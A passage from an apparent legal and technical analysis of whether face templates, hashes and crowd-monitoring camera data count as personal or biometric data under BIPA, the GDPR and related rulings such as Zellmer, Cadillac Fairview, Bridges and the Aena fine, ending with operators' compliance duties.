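*Zellmer* did not settle who must be able to identify the person, or whether identifying someone means knowing their name. Federal trial judges in Illinois disagree about whether BIPA requires an ability to identify at all. In *Konow v. Brink's* (March 2024) and *Brown v. AS Beauty* (May 2024), judges rejected that requirement for biometric identifiers.

Other judges ask whether the defendant could identify the plaintiff. In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy*, customers alleged that CVS had scanned their faces when it took their passport photographs. The judge dismissed the first complaint because the customers had not alleged that CVS had names or addresses to connect with the scans. They then added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal before the scan, and the judge let the case continue.

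The case closest to a repeat-visitor system is *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (Jenkins, 2024). Samsung's Gallery app computes a template for each face in a user's photographs and groups the pictures that seem to show the same person. The judge held that this did not involve biometric identifiers or information, because the app grouped unidentified faces and only the user could add names. The judge required an ability to recognise "an individual's identity", and reasoned that biometric data can be compromised only if someone can connect it to a person.

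That reasoning is less convincing for a template that a company stores on its own server. A thief who has the same model and a named photograph may later be able to link the template to that person, even if the company never could. People also cannot change their faces after a breach, which was one of the Illinois legislature's reasons for passing BIPA.

Ferrero proposes that a template should count if any organisation could use it to identify a specific person. Otherwise, a company that holds no names could collect strangers' templates and pass them to a company that can identify those people, without being liable itself. Critics object that such a rule would be impractical to administer and create excessive liability. It would also cover nearly every accurate face template, since someone usually has a named photograph of the person. But that fits BIPA's list, which includes fingerprints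 whether or not the company that takes them has a database of names.

Even judges who focus on the defendant may accept fairly indirect means of identification. In *Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies* (2024), delivery drivers alleged that home security cameras made by Arlo had scanned their faces. Arlo argued that it was implausible that it would match those scans with public social media profiles. The Californian judge still let the case proceed, finding the allegations about Arlo's ability to identify people sufficient.

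### When a hash represents a picture

The Northern District of Illinois decided *Martell v. X Corp* four days before *Zellmer*. The plaintiff had uploaded a photograph of himself to X, formerly Twitter, which used Microsoft's PhotoDNA program to check images for nudity and similar content. The program computed a hash of each image and compared it with the hashes of other images to find copies. The plaintiff argued that hashing a picture of a face necessarily involved scanning the face's geometry.

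The judge dismissed the claim because the complaint contained no facts to show that the software had scanned the faces in the picture and saved those scans in the hash. He said the hash could be a biometric identifier if the software had done so. A hash may instead represent the whole picture, in which case a match shows that two images are the same, not that they show the same person. A vendor of "hashed" face templates therefore can't rely on the ruling if its hashes match different photographs of one person.

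The judge also thought that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, because otherwise a company could not notify that person and obtain consent. This argument is weaker, because a shop can hand a form to the person in front of its camera without already knowing their name.

### The appeals of 2026

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Samsung case for a different reason. Lee (2026), in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, held that a company possesses or collects biometric data under BIPA only if it has some control over the data itself. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that their templates left their phones or that Samsung could access them. Lee compared Samsung to a company that sells an optical drawing aid, which does not control the portraits its customers draw.

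For that appeal, the court assumed "without deciding" that BIPA covers face templates. It therefore neither adopted nor rejected *Zellmer*, and the trial judge's view on unnamed faces remains disputed.

The control test does little for a shopping centre that stores templates on its own server, but it is more useful to a vendor that sells software and never receives the data. A vendor that also hosts the templates is in a weaker position. In *Heard v. Becton, Dickinson*, the judge first dismissed a claim against a supplier, but allowed it once the plaintiffs alleged that the supplier stored biometric data on its own servers.

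Two other Seventh Circuit rulings that summer also left the definition unsettled. In *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks*, about a tool for trying on glasses online, the company did not dispute that facial geometry is a biometric identifier, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. The court decided the other case, about voice recognition, on an exemption from the Act, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026).

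Bills in the Illinois General Assembly would favour operators by excluding from the state's definition of biometric data any numeric string that "cannot be used to recreate the biometric identifier". An irreversible template would then be exempt even if it could be used to recognise people reliably. The current definition contains no such exclusion, so anyone relying on one should check whether a bill has passed.

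### The Federal Trade Commission on hashing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that make deceptive privacy claims. In July 2024 its staff published a post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, rejecting a claim many vendors make.

The staff argue that people can often reverse a hash by guessing the input. For example, someone can hash every possible Social Security number within seconds and find the one that produces a given code. This works less well for faces, because there are far more possible inputs. The staff also argue that a company can track a person or device with a hash that lets it recognise them again, even if the hash looks meaningless. This second argument applies directly to templates.

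The post's most relevant example for camera operators is Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones. Nomi hashed each phone's network address before storing it, but the FTC alleged in 2015 that the result was still "a persistent unique identifier". A repeat-visitor template likewise identifies returning shoppers by their faces. However, Nomi settled charges that it had misled shoppers about their opt-out choices, so the case does not establish that tracking people with hashes is unlawful in itself.

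The FTC staff consider data anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person. This is stricter than the GDPR, which counts only the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. But the staff post, which was apparently still on the FTC's website in July 2026, is not binding and does not change the definitions in state law. It mainly matters to companies that advertise their hashed templates as anonymous, because that claim could be deceptive even where no biometric statute applies.

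### One visitor under *Zellmer* and *SRB*

In *Zellmer*, as in the EU ruling in *SRB*, the court considered what an organisation could actually do with the data. But the *Zellmer* judges relied on a dictionary that defines "identify" as ascertaining someone's identity, while the EDPB counts distinguishing an unnamed person as identification. A vendor therefore cannot assume that embeddings which reveal no name are outside the law in both the United States and the EU.

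Suppose the shopping centre stores a visitor's template on Monday without a name. On Thursday a camera matches the visitor's face to the template, and a screen shows that visitor an advert for returning customers. The centre has no loyalty scheme and no other record of who the visitor is.

| Approach | What makes the template count? | Result for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | The centre can distinguish this visitor from others | Personal and biometric data |
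| *Konow* and *Brown* | It is a scan of face geometry | BIPA probably applies |
| Ferrero's proposal | Anyone could link it to a specific person | BIPA applies |
| *Zellmer* | It can identify a person, by means the court did not specify | Uncertain |
| Jenkins in the Samsung case | The centre could establish who the visitor is | BIPA does not apply |

*Zellmer* may not apply here, because the centre keeps the template and uses it to recognise the visitor, whereas Facebook had no template of Zellmer and deleted his face signature at once. A judge could distinguish the case on those facts, or could conclude that recognising someone as the "same visitor as Monday" still doesn't establish who they are.

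If the visitor types an email address into a kiosk while the camera scans their face, the centre is in the same position as CVS after the customers amended their complaint. Even a judge who thinks BIPA applies only when the defendant can identify people could then apply it. Under the GDPR, the template was already personal data, and the email address only makes identification easier.

The two systems give more similar results for an independent researcher who receives the template without the model or any photographs. She may be unable to identify anyone under either *SRB* or the narrower Illinois approach. If the centre instead sells the template to a company with a gallery of named faces, EU law treats the template as personal data for both the company and the centre. But an Illinois judge who looks only at the centre's own ability to identify people could find that BIPA doesn't apply to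 the centre.

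## Classifying a crowd-monitoring system

Operators tend to describe a crowd-monitoring system by the totals it usually reports, but to produce those totals the software may create photographs, embeddings and records of people's movements. Each of these needs its own classification. A regulator should therefore begin by listing what data exists in the camera's memory, on the device that analyses the pictures, on the vendor's servers and in the reports, and how long it is kept in each place.

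### Cadillac Fairview's five million embeddings

Between 31 May and 31 July 2018, the mall owner Cadillac Fairview ran a system it called "Anonymous Video Analytics" in 12 malls, with software from Mappedin. Cameras behind the glass of touch-screen mall directories captured users' faces, and the system estimated their age and gender. In July 2018, someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory in one of the company's Calgary malls with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" on its screen.

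Three Canadian privacy commissioners investigated and published their findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020). Cadillac Fairview told them that the system worked in real time and kept only anonymous estimates. The investigators copied data from a directory, obtained Mappedin's database and found rather more:

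| Where | What Cadillac Fairview described | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Camera memory | No photographs, except during testing | A photograph of each face, for a few milliseconds |
| Directory | Face detection, with age and gender estimates | Those estimates, a random number for each face and a face embedding |
| Mappedin's server | Anonymous estimates | 5,061,324 embeddings, with the camera, mall and time |
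| Reports | Anonymous totals | Totals on traffic and directory use |

The embeddings came from FaceNet, a face-recognition model. The system used them to tell apart the faces in front of a camera, and anyone who left and came back got a new random number. Mappedin could not explain why it had also stored the embeddings, because the programmer responsible no longer worked there. The company had taken the server out of service, but it was easy to switch on again with all the data intact.

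Cadillac Fairview hired a professor, who concluded that nobody could trace the stored age and gender estimates back to a customer. His opinion was of limited use because he had seen only parts of the program and some correspondence, not the database. The commissioners agreed that such estimates would not be personal information on their own. But Mappedin had stored each one with an embedding, a place and a time, and in the commissioners' view that combination made the estimates personal information too.

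The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the embeddings to identify people. They still considered the embeddings sensitive, partly because someone could compare them with the many photographs on the internet.

Under the GDPR, the stored embeddings would be personal and biometric data. Whether they would also be special-category data is less clear, because Article 9(1) depends on the purpose of the processing, and nobody could name a purpose. An operator that keeps embeddings by mistake might therefore avoid the stricter rules for special-category data, but the ordinary rules still forbid keeping personal data without a purpose.

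The inventory should also include test material. Mappedin had kept sixteen one-hour videos from calibrating the system in two malls, and three of them had sound.

### Two answers on hashed phone addresses

The commissioners reached a different conclusion about phones. Cadillac Fairview used the Wi-Fi networks in all 19 of its Canadian malls to detect visitors' phones, including those of people who never logged in. Each phone sent out an identifier called a MAC address, which another vendor, Aislelabs, hashed. Aislelabs then replaced the hash with a random identifier.

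The software could distinguish new visitors from returning ones and record their walking paths, but it could only narrow a phone's location to a zone containing several shops. Toronto's Eaton Centre had 29 zones.

Applying the Canadian test, the commissioners saw no "serious possibility" of linking this information to the phone's owner. The location data covered only the malls and their immediate surroundings, too little to reveal where someone lived or worked. The hashing and random identifiers also made it impractical to connect a record with other information about the owner.

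This reasoning is open to doubt. To recognise a returning visitor, the software has to give the same phone the same identifier each time. Aislelabs also let people opt out by entering their phone's address on a website. It then discarded any earlier information about that phone, so the vendor, at least, could apparently use an address to find the matching record.

French authorities took a stricter view of a similar plan. In February 2015 the advertising company JCDecaux asked the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, for permission to run a four-week test at La Défense, the Paris business district. The company wanted to estimate pedestrian numbers and routes with six Wi-Fi boxes on its advertising panels (Council of State, 2017). According to Osborne Clarke, the boxes would have covered a radius of 25 metres, and the company planned to add secret data to each phone's address and hash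 the result with a key.

JCDecaux argued that this almost immediate anonymisation entitled it to give pedestrians less information, according to CMS's *L'anonymisation des données personnelles devant le Conseil d'Etat*. The CNIL replied that the method was only pseudonymisation and refused permission, and the Conseil d'État upheld the refusal. Osborne Clarke notes that JCDecaux also wanted to know how often the same person passed a panel. That required an identifier that stayed the same.

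The French authorities asked whether JCDecaux could connect two records of the same phone, while the Canadian commissioners asked whether anyone could find out whose phone it was. The EDPB's draft guidelines are closer to the French approach, since they treat people as identifiable when a company recognises their devices across websites. An operator in the EU therefore can't safely rely on the Canadian finding. That finding would also be a weak precedent for faces, because people publish photographs of their faces but rarely publish their phones' MAC addresses.

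### Five designs at one festival

A hypothetical festival runs from midnight to midnight on six Saturdays, with 60,000 visitors each time. It has 40 camera sites, each covering a gate and the path beside it. The organiser is the controller and could buy any of five products. The table classifies these products under the GDPR, assuming that the last three use face embeddings.

| Design | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Special-category data? |
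|---|---|---|---|
| Head counts and density maps | Yes, from capture until the software discards the frame; the totals usually are not | No | No |
| Tracks within one camera | Yes, from capture until nobody can connect the track to a person | Only if the tracker computes embeddings that could identify someone | Disputed for such embeddings; otherwise no |
| Cross-camera matching with daily key changes | Yes, from capture; routes may stay personal after the keys are gone | Yes, from the first embedding | Yes, from the first embedding |
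| Returning-visitor counts over weeks | Yes, from capture until the system deletes the template | Yes, from the first embedding | Yes, from the first embedding |
| Watchlist search with instant deletion | Yes, from capture, for everyone | Yes, from the embedding until its deletion | Yes, for everyone the system scans |

The last column follows the EDPB's view of unnamed recognition and covers only special-category status that comes from biometrics.

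### Head counts and density maps

A head counter finds the heads in each frame and adds them up. A density map shows how many people are in each part of the picture. Neither product needs an embedding or has to match heads across frames, so neither creates biometric data.

The frames themselves are still personal data, as Milan's transport agency, AMAT, learned after setting up two cameras to count pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles. The software analysed each frame for a twentieth of a second, and staff saw only the resulting records and 15-minute totals. AMAT argued that it never acquired any images, because the software detected each person as a simple shape and immediately converted that shape into a number.

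The Italian data-protection authority (Garante) rejected that argument in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. The software had to receive an image in recognisable form before turning it into a number. Receiving the image was processing of personal data, however briefly it lasted and even if no human was involved.

The authority classified the footage, but not the quarter-hour totals, as personal data, and it dropped its initial objection to AMAT's legal basis. DLA Piper reported a fine of €9,000. The violations concerned incomplete and inaccurate notices, a risk assessment that AMAT could not prove it had written in time, and a data-protection officer who had drafted that assessment herself.

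France takes a similar position. CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) separates "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses images automatically, from biometric recognition, which is meant to identify or authenticate someone uniquely. Augmented cameras capture personal data, but Article 9's rules on biometrics do not apply to them.

The CNIL also describes a lighter regime for statistics, under which an operator may be able to exclude people's right to object. To qualify, a system must not keep the images, and its results must be anonymous totals. It also must not have a "directly operational" purpose, which rules out systems designed to trigger an immediate decision. A system that measures crowding on the metro and shows passengers which carriages are emptiest could qualify, according to the CNIL.

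A festival screen that directs visitors to quieter gates looks much like the metro example. An alert that sends stewards to a dangerous crush probably does not qualify, even though it may be the best reason to install the cameras. France's 2023 Olympics law allowed certain public services to detect crowd density and sudden crowd movements at large events, but banned biometric processing. According to the CNIL's 2024 summary, that experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025, so an organiser should check what has replaced it.

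Head-counting systems often include extras such as age estimation. These do not by themselves mean the system processes biometric data under the GDPR, but they may still be unlawful. In July 2025 the CNIL concluded that using cameras to estimate customers' ages in tobacconists' shops was neither necessary nor proportionate (Lewis Silkin, *Surveillance or safeguard*, 2025).

### Tracks within one camera

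To measure queues or walking speeds, the software has to follow each person from frame to frame, which it can often do by position alone. At 20 frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only 7 centimetres between frames, so the nearest head in the next frame is nearly always the same person's.

A crowd-monitoring system might record that a person it labels track 731 entered the camera's view at 14:02:05, stopped at the bar for four minutes and left at 14:09:30. This record is personal data while the organiser has the footage or a guard is watching the screen, because someone could then find the person and treat them differently. It isn't biometric data, because it describes where the person was rather than a characteristic of their body.

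Tracking people by position fails when they block one another from view, which happens constantly in a dense crowd. The vendor may then add embeddings so that the tracker can match people correctly when they reappear. Cadillac Fairview's directories used FaceNet for a similar purpose. If the vendor's embeddings are good enough to recognise someone, they are biometric data, even if the software deletes them when the person walks out of view.

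Article 9 is harder to apply here. The organiser can argue that following someone for thirty seconds in one continuous shot does not identify them in any ordinary sense. But the software compares faces to establish that the person who went behind a pillar is the one who came out, which is a small-scale version of what the EDPB calls biometric identification. No court has settled this question, and the organiser can avoid it by choosing a tracker that relies on position and perhaps clothing colour.

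### Cross-camera matching with daily key changes

The third product computes an embedding at each site, transforms it with a secret key and matches it against the embeddings from the other sites. At midnight it deletes the key and creates a new one for the next Saturday. The vendor calls the result anonymous.

The key does not change the classification during the day, because the system can still recognise the same visitor at gate 4 and gate 30. The data is biometric and special-category from the first embedding, before any match. After the key changes, the system can no longer compare one Saturday's templates with the next Saturday's, but it can still compare templates from the same day until it deletes them.

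Even after that deletion, the organiser may keep the routes. If each visitor passes five sites at random times, the system records 300,000 sightings, or about 78 for each site in each quarter of an hour. Someone who saw a friend pass one site would have about 78 candidates. With two sightings, the expected number of strangers who match both is only 0.1:

60,000 × (78/60,000)² ≈ 0.1

Real visitors move in groups and follow the crowd, so the true number would be higher. But two or three sightings will often be enough to pick out a friend's route and learn where else they went. An organiser that wants anonymous results should therefore delete the individual routes as well and keep only totals for each stretch of path.

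### Returning-visitor counts over weeks

A system that counts visitors who return from one Saturday to the next can't discard its keys every night. Its templates therefore have the same status as those the shopping centre kept for 30 days.

If the embeddings were too crude to identify anyone uniquely, as the organiser might argue, the count would be useless. By the sixth Saturday the system could hold 300,000 templates from earlier weeks. At a false match rate of one in a million, each newcomer would match 0.3 strangers on average. If the comparisons are independent, the system would wrongly classify about 26% of newcomers as returning visitors. A credible count needs embeddings that can tell one person from hundreds of thousands of others, and those clearly allow unique identification.

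Reusable tickets could provide the same count without biometrics. Ticket numbers linked to buyers are personal data too, but Article 9 would not normally apply to them.

### Watchlist search with instant deletion

The fifth product compares every visitor with a list of banned people and immediately deletes the visitor's template if there is no match. The English and Welsh courts examined this design in a challenge to South Wales Police, which used a system called AFR Locate between May 2017 and April 2019.

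Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed police cameras had scanned his face twice, in Cardiff city centre and at a peaceful protest. He was not on a watchlist, so the system would have discarded his data immediately. According to the Law Gazette, the High Court ruled that even momentary storage of biometric data engages the right to private life.

In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the High Court also considered whether the police were processing biometric data to uniquely identify passers-by, or only people on the watchlist. It decided that they were doing so for both groups, because the system cannot compare passers-by with the list unless the template distinguishes them from other people. The case arose under Britain's rules for police rather than the GDPR, but those rules use nearly the same words about unique identification. The EDPB applied similar reasoning to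 hotel guests whose faces were scanned by a system looking for VIPs.

Bridges lost in 2019 because the High Court considered the police's legal framework adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, allowing his appeal on three of five grounds and ruling the use of the system unlawful, according to ITPro's *Police use of facial recognition ruled unlawful in the UK*. Both courts treated passers-by as covered by the law even though their templates were deleted immediately. An Australian tribunal reached the same conclusion about deletion in the Bunnings case.

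"Instant deletion of non-matches" also does not cover people whom the system matches by mistake. If the festival's watchlist has 50 names, scanning each visitor once takes 3 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, about 30 of these would produce a false alert. The system would keep those visitors' data and show it to a guard.

The closest ruling of 2026 concerns a search after the event rather than live crowd analytics. Police in Vienna automatically compared a photograph from a climate protest in March 2023 with a database of more than 600,000 faces. They then opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, which brought the complaint. The Austrian Data Protection Authority ruled the search unlawful because it had no clear legal basis, Voice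 of Vienna reported in July in *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* (2026).

The ruling matters even to an organiser who uses the simplest head counter if they keep the footage, because someone could later run a face search on that footage. The organiser's inventory should therefore state how long they keep the footage and who can request it.

### Blurred faces, bodies and gait

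Some vendors blur or ignore faces and conclude that what remains is anonymous. The Italian authority has rejected this conclusion twice.

In January 2024 Italy's data-protection authority fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two EU-funded research projects, as Statewatch's *Italy* reports. MARVEL used software to look for threats to public safety in footage from the city's security cameras and recordings from street microphones. PROTECTOR combined footage with hateful messages from social media to identify risks to places of worship. The city said it had anonymised MARVEL's data immediately after collection, but the authority found that the techniques did not adequately prevent re-identification.

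The authority also ordered the city to delete the data. Caso (2024), in *Verso una città smart e dispotica*, notes that the authority considered the lack of a legal basis more serious because the information concerned crimes and religious beliefs. Trento had shared PROTECTOR's data with the Antwerp police and Bulgaria's interior ministry.

MARVEL's *E2F2C Privacy preservation mechanisms* describes a search for methods that protect people in recordings while preserving information about the scene. These aims conflict because the scene includes people's clothes, companions and activities, which can help identify them. Disguising a voice also leaves the words intact, and those can include names and addresses.

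While setting up its cameras, AMAT recorded 150 hours of video over 27 days. It used software to blur the faces and number plates, then kept the blurred video for a week or, for selected clips, until the project ended. In its AMAT decision, the authority said people could still be identified by their build, clothing, distinctive features and position in the picture. News reports, witnesses or the location of a camera, such as outside a school or a doctor's surgery, could also help identify them. The authority added that someone could be followed between the city's cameras, and cited its Trento decision as taking the same view.

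AMAT objected that it could not track anyone between cameras. This is a reasonable objection to part of the decision, because the authority relied on an "abstract" possibility, whereas the GDPR considers only the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. The authority also decided the case five months before *SRB*. The result still seems right for most of the footage, since a neighbour or colleague can easily recognise someone in a familiar coat on a familiar street.

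These decisions concern only whether blurred footage is personal data. Whether it is biometric data depends on what the software computes from it. Many systems follow people between cameras using an embedding of the whole body, which vendors may describe as "no facial recognition". The GDPR's definition of biometric data is not limited to faces and includes behavioural characteristics, so an embedding of someone's gait (the way they walk) can qualify.

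A whole-body embedding may reflect clothes, build, posture, hair and sometimes the face. If it depends almost entirely on clothes, it is personal data but not biometric data, and it stops matching the visitor once they change clothes. An embedding that depends on build or gait may still match the same visitor a week later.

The organiser can test this by asking volunteers to walk past two cameras, then put on different coats, hats and masks and walk past again. If the system still links their visits, it is using something about their bodies, and the organiser should assume that the embeddings are biometric data unless they are too imprecise to single anyone out.

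As with protected templates, time and location can help identify a person even when the embedding is weak. At a false match rate of 1%, a body embedding would wrongly match about 600 of 60,000 visitors. If the search is limited to the 200 people who reached the next camera within five minutes, it would wrongly match only about two, and walking direction might rule them out.

The combined record would then be personal data, because it lets the organiser follow one visitor. The embedding alone would probably not be biometric data on the ICO's reading, under which the biometric information must single someone out accurately by itself. This is the best argument for a vendor of body-based tracking, but it gets weaker as the embeddings improve, and it does not work for a product that recognises people across weeks.

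### When a total describes one person

Operators are usually most confident that their totals are anonymous, and they are often right. A count of 8,412 people using the northern gates between two and three o'clock reveals nothing about any of them. But totals stop being anonymous if the organiser divides the crowd too finely.

Suppose the festival's report counts visitors by entrance, exit and the quarter of an hour in which they left. With 40 entrances, 40 exits and 96 quarter-hours in the day, the table has:

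40 × 40 × 96 = 153,600 cells

There are 60,000 visitors, or about 0.4 per cell. If they were spread at random, about 104,000 cells would be empty, and about 82% of the 50,000 or so occupied cells would contain exactly one person. Real crowds favour certain gates and times, which would lower that share, but unusual combinations would still stand out.

A cell with one person in it can reveal something new about a visitor to someone who already knows part of the combination of entrance, exit and time of departure. If someone saw a colleague leave alone by gate 12 at 4.10 in the morning, and the table shows only one departure from that gate in that quarter of an hour, they can look up where the colleague came in. But such a cell does not necessarily identify anyone, and an onlooker who already knows all three details learns nothing new from it.

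This works mainly at quiet times, because on average about 16 people leave through each gate every 15 minutes. Adding another column, such as whether visitors stopped at the medical tent, is more dangerous because an onlooker who knows someone's entrance, exit and time of departure could then learn something about their health. The EDPB would call that a specific and meaningful inference.

A live density map can also make a person identifiable. If it shows one person beside the staff entrance at four in the morning, the night manager may know who that is.

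The organiser can make its table safer by using larger categories. Five groups of gates and 24 hours give 5 × 5 × 24 = 600 cells, with an average of 100 visitors each. It can then hide any cells that are still small, but it also has to check the totals, because if a row adds up to 212 and its visible cells add up to 211, anyone can work out that the hidden cell contains one person.

A regulator can also use such a table to learn how the system works. Head counts at the gates show how many people came in and how many went out, but not which entrance each departing visitor used. If a vendor claims its product only counts heads but its report contains an entrance-by-exit table, the regulator should ask how the system matched each visitor's entry to their exit.

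## What an operator must do after classifying the data

Anonymising personal data is itself processing, even if the operator keeps only totals. Under paragraph 38 of the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, the operator therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. If any of the data is special-category, the operator also needs an exception under Article 9(2).

A festival that matches faces between cameras and publishes only the number of people on each path therefore needs an exception, even if those numbers are harmless, but it may not need a separate one for the anonymisation. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis and exception for the original processing also cover the anonymisation if both are part of the same activity and serve the same purposes. A gym whose members have validly consented to face checks at the door could probably reduce its entry log to anonymous totals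 as part of controlling entry, but it could not assume that the same consent covers turning the templates into statistics for an advertiser.

| GDPR duty | Anonymous | Personal, but not special-category | Special-category biometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None to use the result, but one to produce it | Article 6 | Article 6 and an Article 9(2) exception |
| Impact assessment | Only for the steps that produce the result | If a high risk is likely, as with large-scale systematic monitoring of public places | Always for large-scale use, and often for smaller systems |
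| Notice | At the camera, explaining the anonymisation | Yes | Yes |
| Access and erasure | No | Yes, subject to Article 11 | Yes, subject to Article 11 |
| Security breach | Check whether the data is still anonymous | Report it unless a risk to people is unlikely | The same, but a high risk is more likely |

If the data is anonymous only for a recipient, the controller's own copy still belongs in one of the other two columns.

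### Legal bases and the problem of consent

A private organiser that only counts people can usually rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, but it has to weigh them against the interests of the people it films. The EDPB treats immediate anonymisation and deletion of the originals as factors in the organiser's favour. A public authority can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and must instead rely on a task laid down in law.

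A private company that wants to match faces usually has to rely on explicit consent, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9(2) that permit processing special-category data.

Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it. Walking past a sign does not normally meet those conditions, according to the EDPB's video guidelines. Even if 99% of a festival's 60,000 visitors agreed in the ticket app, a camera at a shared gate would scan 600 people who hadn't. The organiser would need separate lanes for people who agreed and people who didn't, and the lane without face scanning could be no worse than the other. If people had to consent to get a ticket, their consent would probably not be freely given.

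Spanish airports had an easier task because their passengers, unlike people crossing a public square, had enrolled. Aena's *Airport biometric privacy policy* describes a service in which the airport operator emails passengers whenever it receives a boarding card they could use with the service. Passengers then present themselves at a marked device, and they can revoke their consent at any time.

Public bodies have more often relied on national law. Article 9(2)(g) allows processing for a substantial public interest if the law is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. The Dutch exception for authentication and security is an example. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which requires strict necessity and a basis in law.

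A general duty to keep order has been a weak legal basis for scanning crowds. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police relied on their common-law powers, data-protection legislation and local policies. The Court of Appeal found these left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A public body should be able to identify a law that deals with the kind of matching it plans.

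Even then, the operator has to show that its own system is necessary. In a document on access control at Spain's interior ministry, the AEPD wrote that a public facility does not automatically justify biometrics and that the impact assessment must justify their use. The law firm ECIJA (2025) thought the most striking development in access control was the AEPD's first clear acceptance of consent as a possible basis. But this does little for an operator filming a street, which can't readily ask people for consent as a building's management can at the door.

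A new exception in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, lets providers and deployers of AI systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. An organiser might use it to check whether its software misses people with darker skin, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It would have to delete the data afterwards and could not share it. The exception doesn't cover running the system on the public.

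### The impact assessment that cost Aena €10 million

An impact assessment under Article 35 must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. The operator must finish the assessment before the processing begins. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the operator must also consult the regulator before starting.

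Aena's biometric boarding programme began with pilots in 2019 and registered more than 62,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. Passengers used their faces instead of repeatedly showing documents. A complaint by the non-profit Fundación Éticas and an anonymous individual led to an investigation, and Aena suspended the programme in June 2024.

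The AEPD decided the case on 6 November 2025, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A*. The AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026) gives the fine as €10,043,002 and lists only one infringement, of Article 35. According to CMS, it was Spain's largest data-protection fine to date, slightly above Google's €10 million fine.

Aena did have assessments. The AEPD's objection was that they did not justify the system:

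- **Necessity:** Aena had not shown why it needed faces when QR codes, digital boarding passes and document scans were available.
- **Design:** it compared each passenger with a central database, which increased the harm a leak could do and reduced passengers' control.
- **Information:** passengers did not get clear explanations of the risks, the retention periods or how to withdraw consent.
- **Evidence:** Aena had not properly documented how it obtained consent.

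The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) adds that the system collected biometric data and the full contents of identity documents and boarding passes, which is more than staff normally need for a manual check. The AEPD also confirmed the suspension of the biometric processing until Aena completes a compliant assessment. Such a suspension could cost an operator that has already bought the cameras more than the fine.

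Aena (2025) replied that the AEPD had fined it for a supposed breach of a formal duty. It said that it had written the assessments before the programmes started, that passengers had given informed consent, and that no data had leaked. Aena also announced an appeal, so anyone citing the fine should check whether a court has since ruled on it.

The absence of a leak is a reasonable argument for a smaller fine, but it doesn't answer the objection about QR codes. The timing of the assessment is less clear. In September 2022 Aena refused to release the assessment of a system it was then introducing because the document was still in preparation, according to *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a decision by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno. That document may have been a later version, so the refusal doesn't prove that the 2019 pilots started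 without an assessment.

In its airport opinion, the EDPB (2024) said an operator could meet the necessity test by showing that no less intrusive solution would achieve the same objective equally well. An operator needs figures to show this. Suppose the festival wants to replace ticket scans with face checks, and trials show that a face check saves two seconds per visitor. Each of its 40 gates admits 1,500 people a day, so the saving is 50 minutes per gate, spread over the day. In its assessment, the festival should compare that saving with the effect of opening two more gates at busy times. If it writes only that biometrics are "faster and more secure", its assessment will have the same weakness as Aena's.

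### Notices, retention and security

The operator should put up a sign that people can read before they walk into the camera's view. The sign should identify the operator, explain what the cameras do and why, and link to the full notice. Under paragraph 40 of the EDPB's draft, the operator should state that it processes personal data to produce anonymous data. It should not use "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable.

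A sign that says "Anonymous visitor analytics" would therefore be misleading if the system recognises returning visitors. A more accurate sign would say "We scan your face and keep a template for 30 days to see whether you come back". An operator reluctant to display that should probably reconsider the system.

The operator needs a retention period for each kind of data, including backups, test recordings and keys. Making an anonymous copy does not shorten the period for the originals. If a festival publishes totals on Sunday but keeps the video until Christmas, it still has to justify keeping the video.

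Template protection is most useful for security. Encrypting templates, giving each its own key or leaving the key with the individual can reduce the damage from a theft. The operator should also limit who can run a search, since someone with access to the matching screen can track a person without stealing any data.

### Vendor contracts and breaches

Article 28 requires a contract that binds the vendor to the controller's documented instructions and covers confidentiality, security, subcontractors, audits, and deletion or return of the data. A face-recognition contract should also forbid the vendor to train its models on the embeddings or store them for debugging. An audit to enforce that clause might have uncovered the five million embeddings that Cadillac Fairview's vendor could not explain.

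The vendor has its own duties even if it can't recognise anyone. According to the EDPB, these include keeping records, securing the data and reporting breaches to the controller. Calling the templates "anonymous" in a contract does not remove these duties.

After a breach, the controller has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected, unless an exception applies, such as when the data was effectively encrypted. Article 34 allows a public announcement where contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The shopping centre has no addresses for unnamed visitors, so it might have to put up posters.

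A breach can also make anonymous data identifiable, for instance by exposing a secret model. Under paragraph 42, the organisation that suffered the breach must then work out whether it has a duty to report it.

### Finding an unnamed person's template

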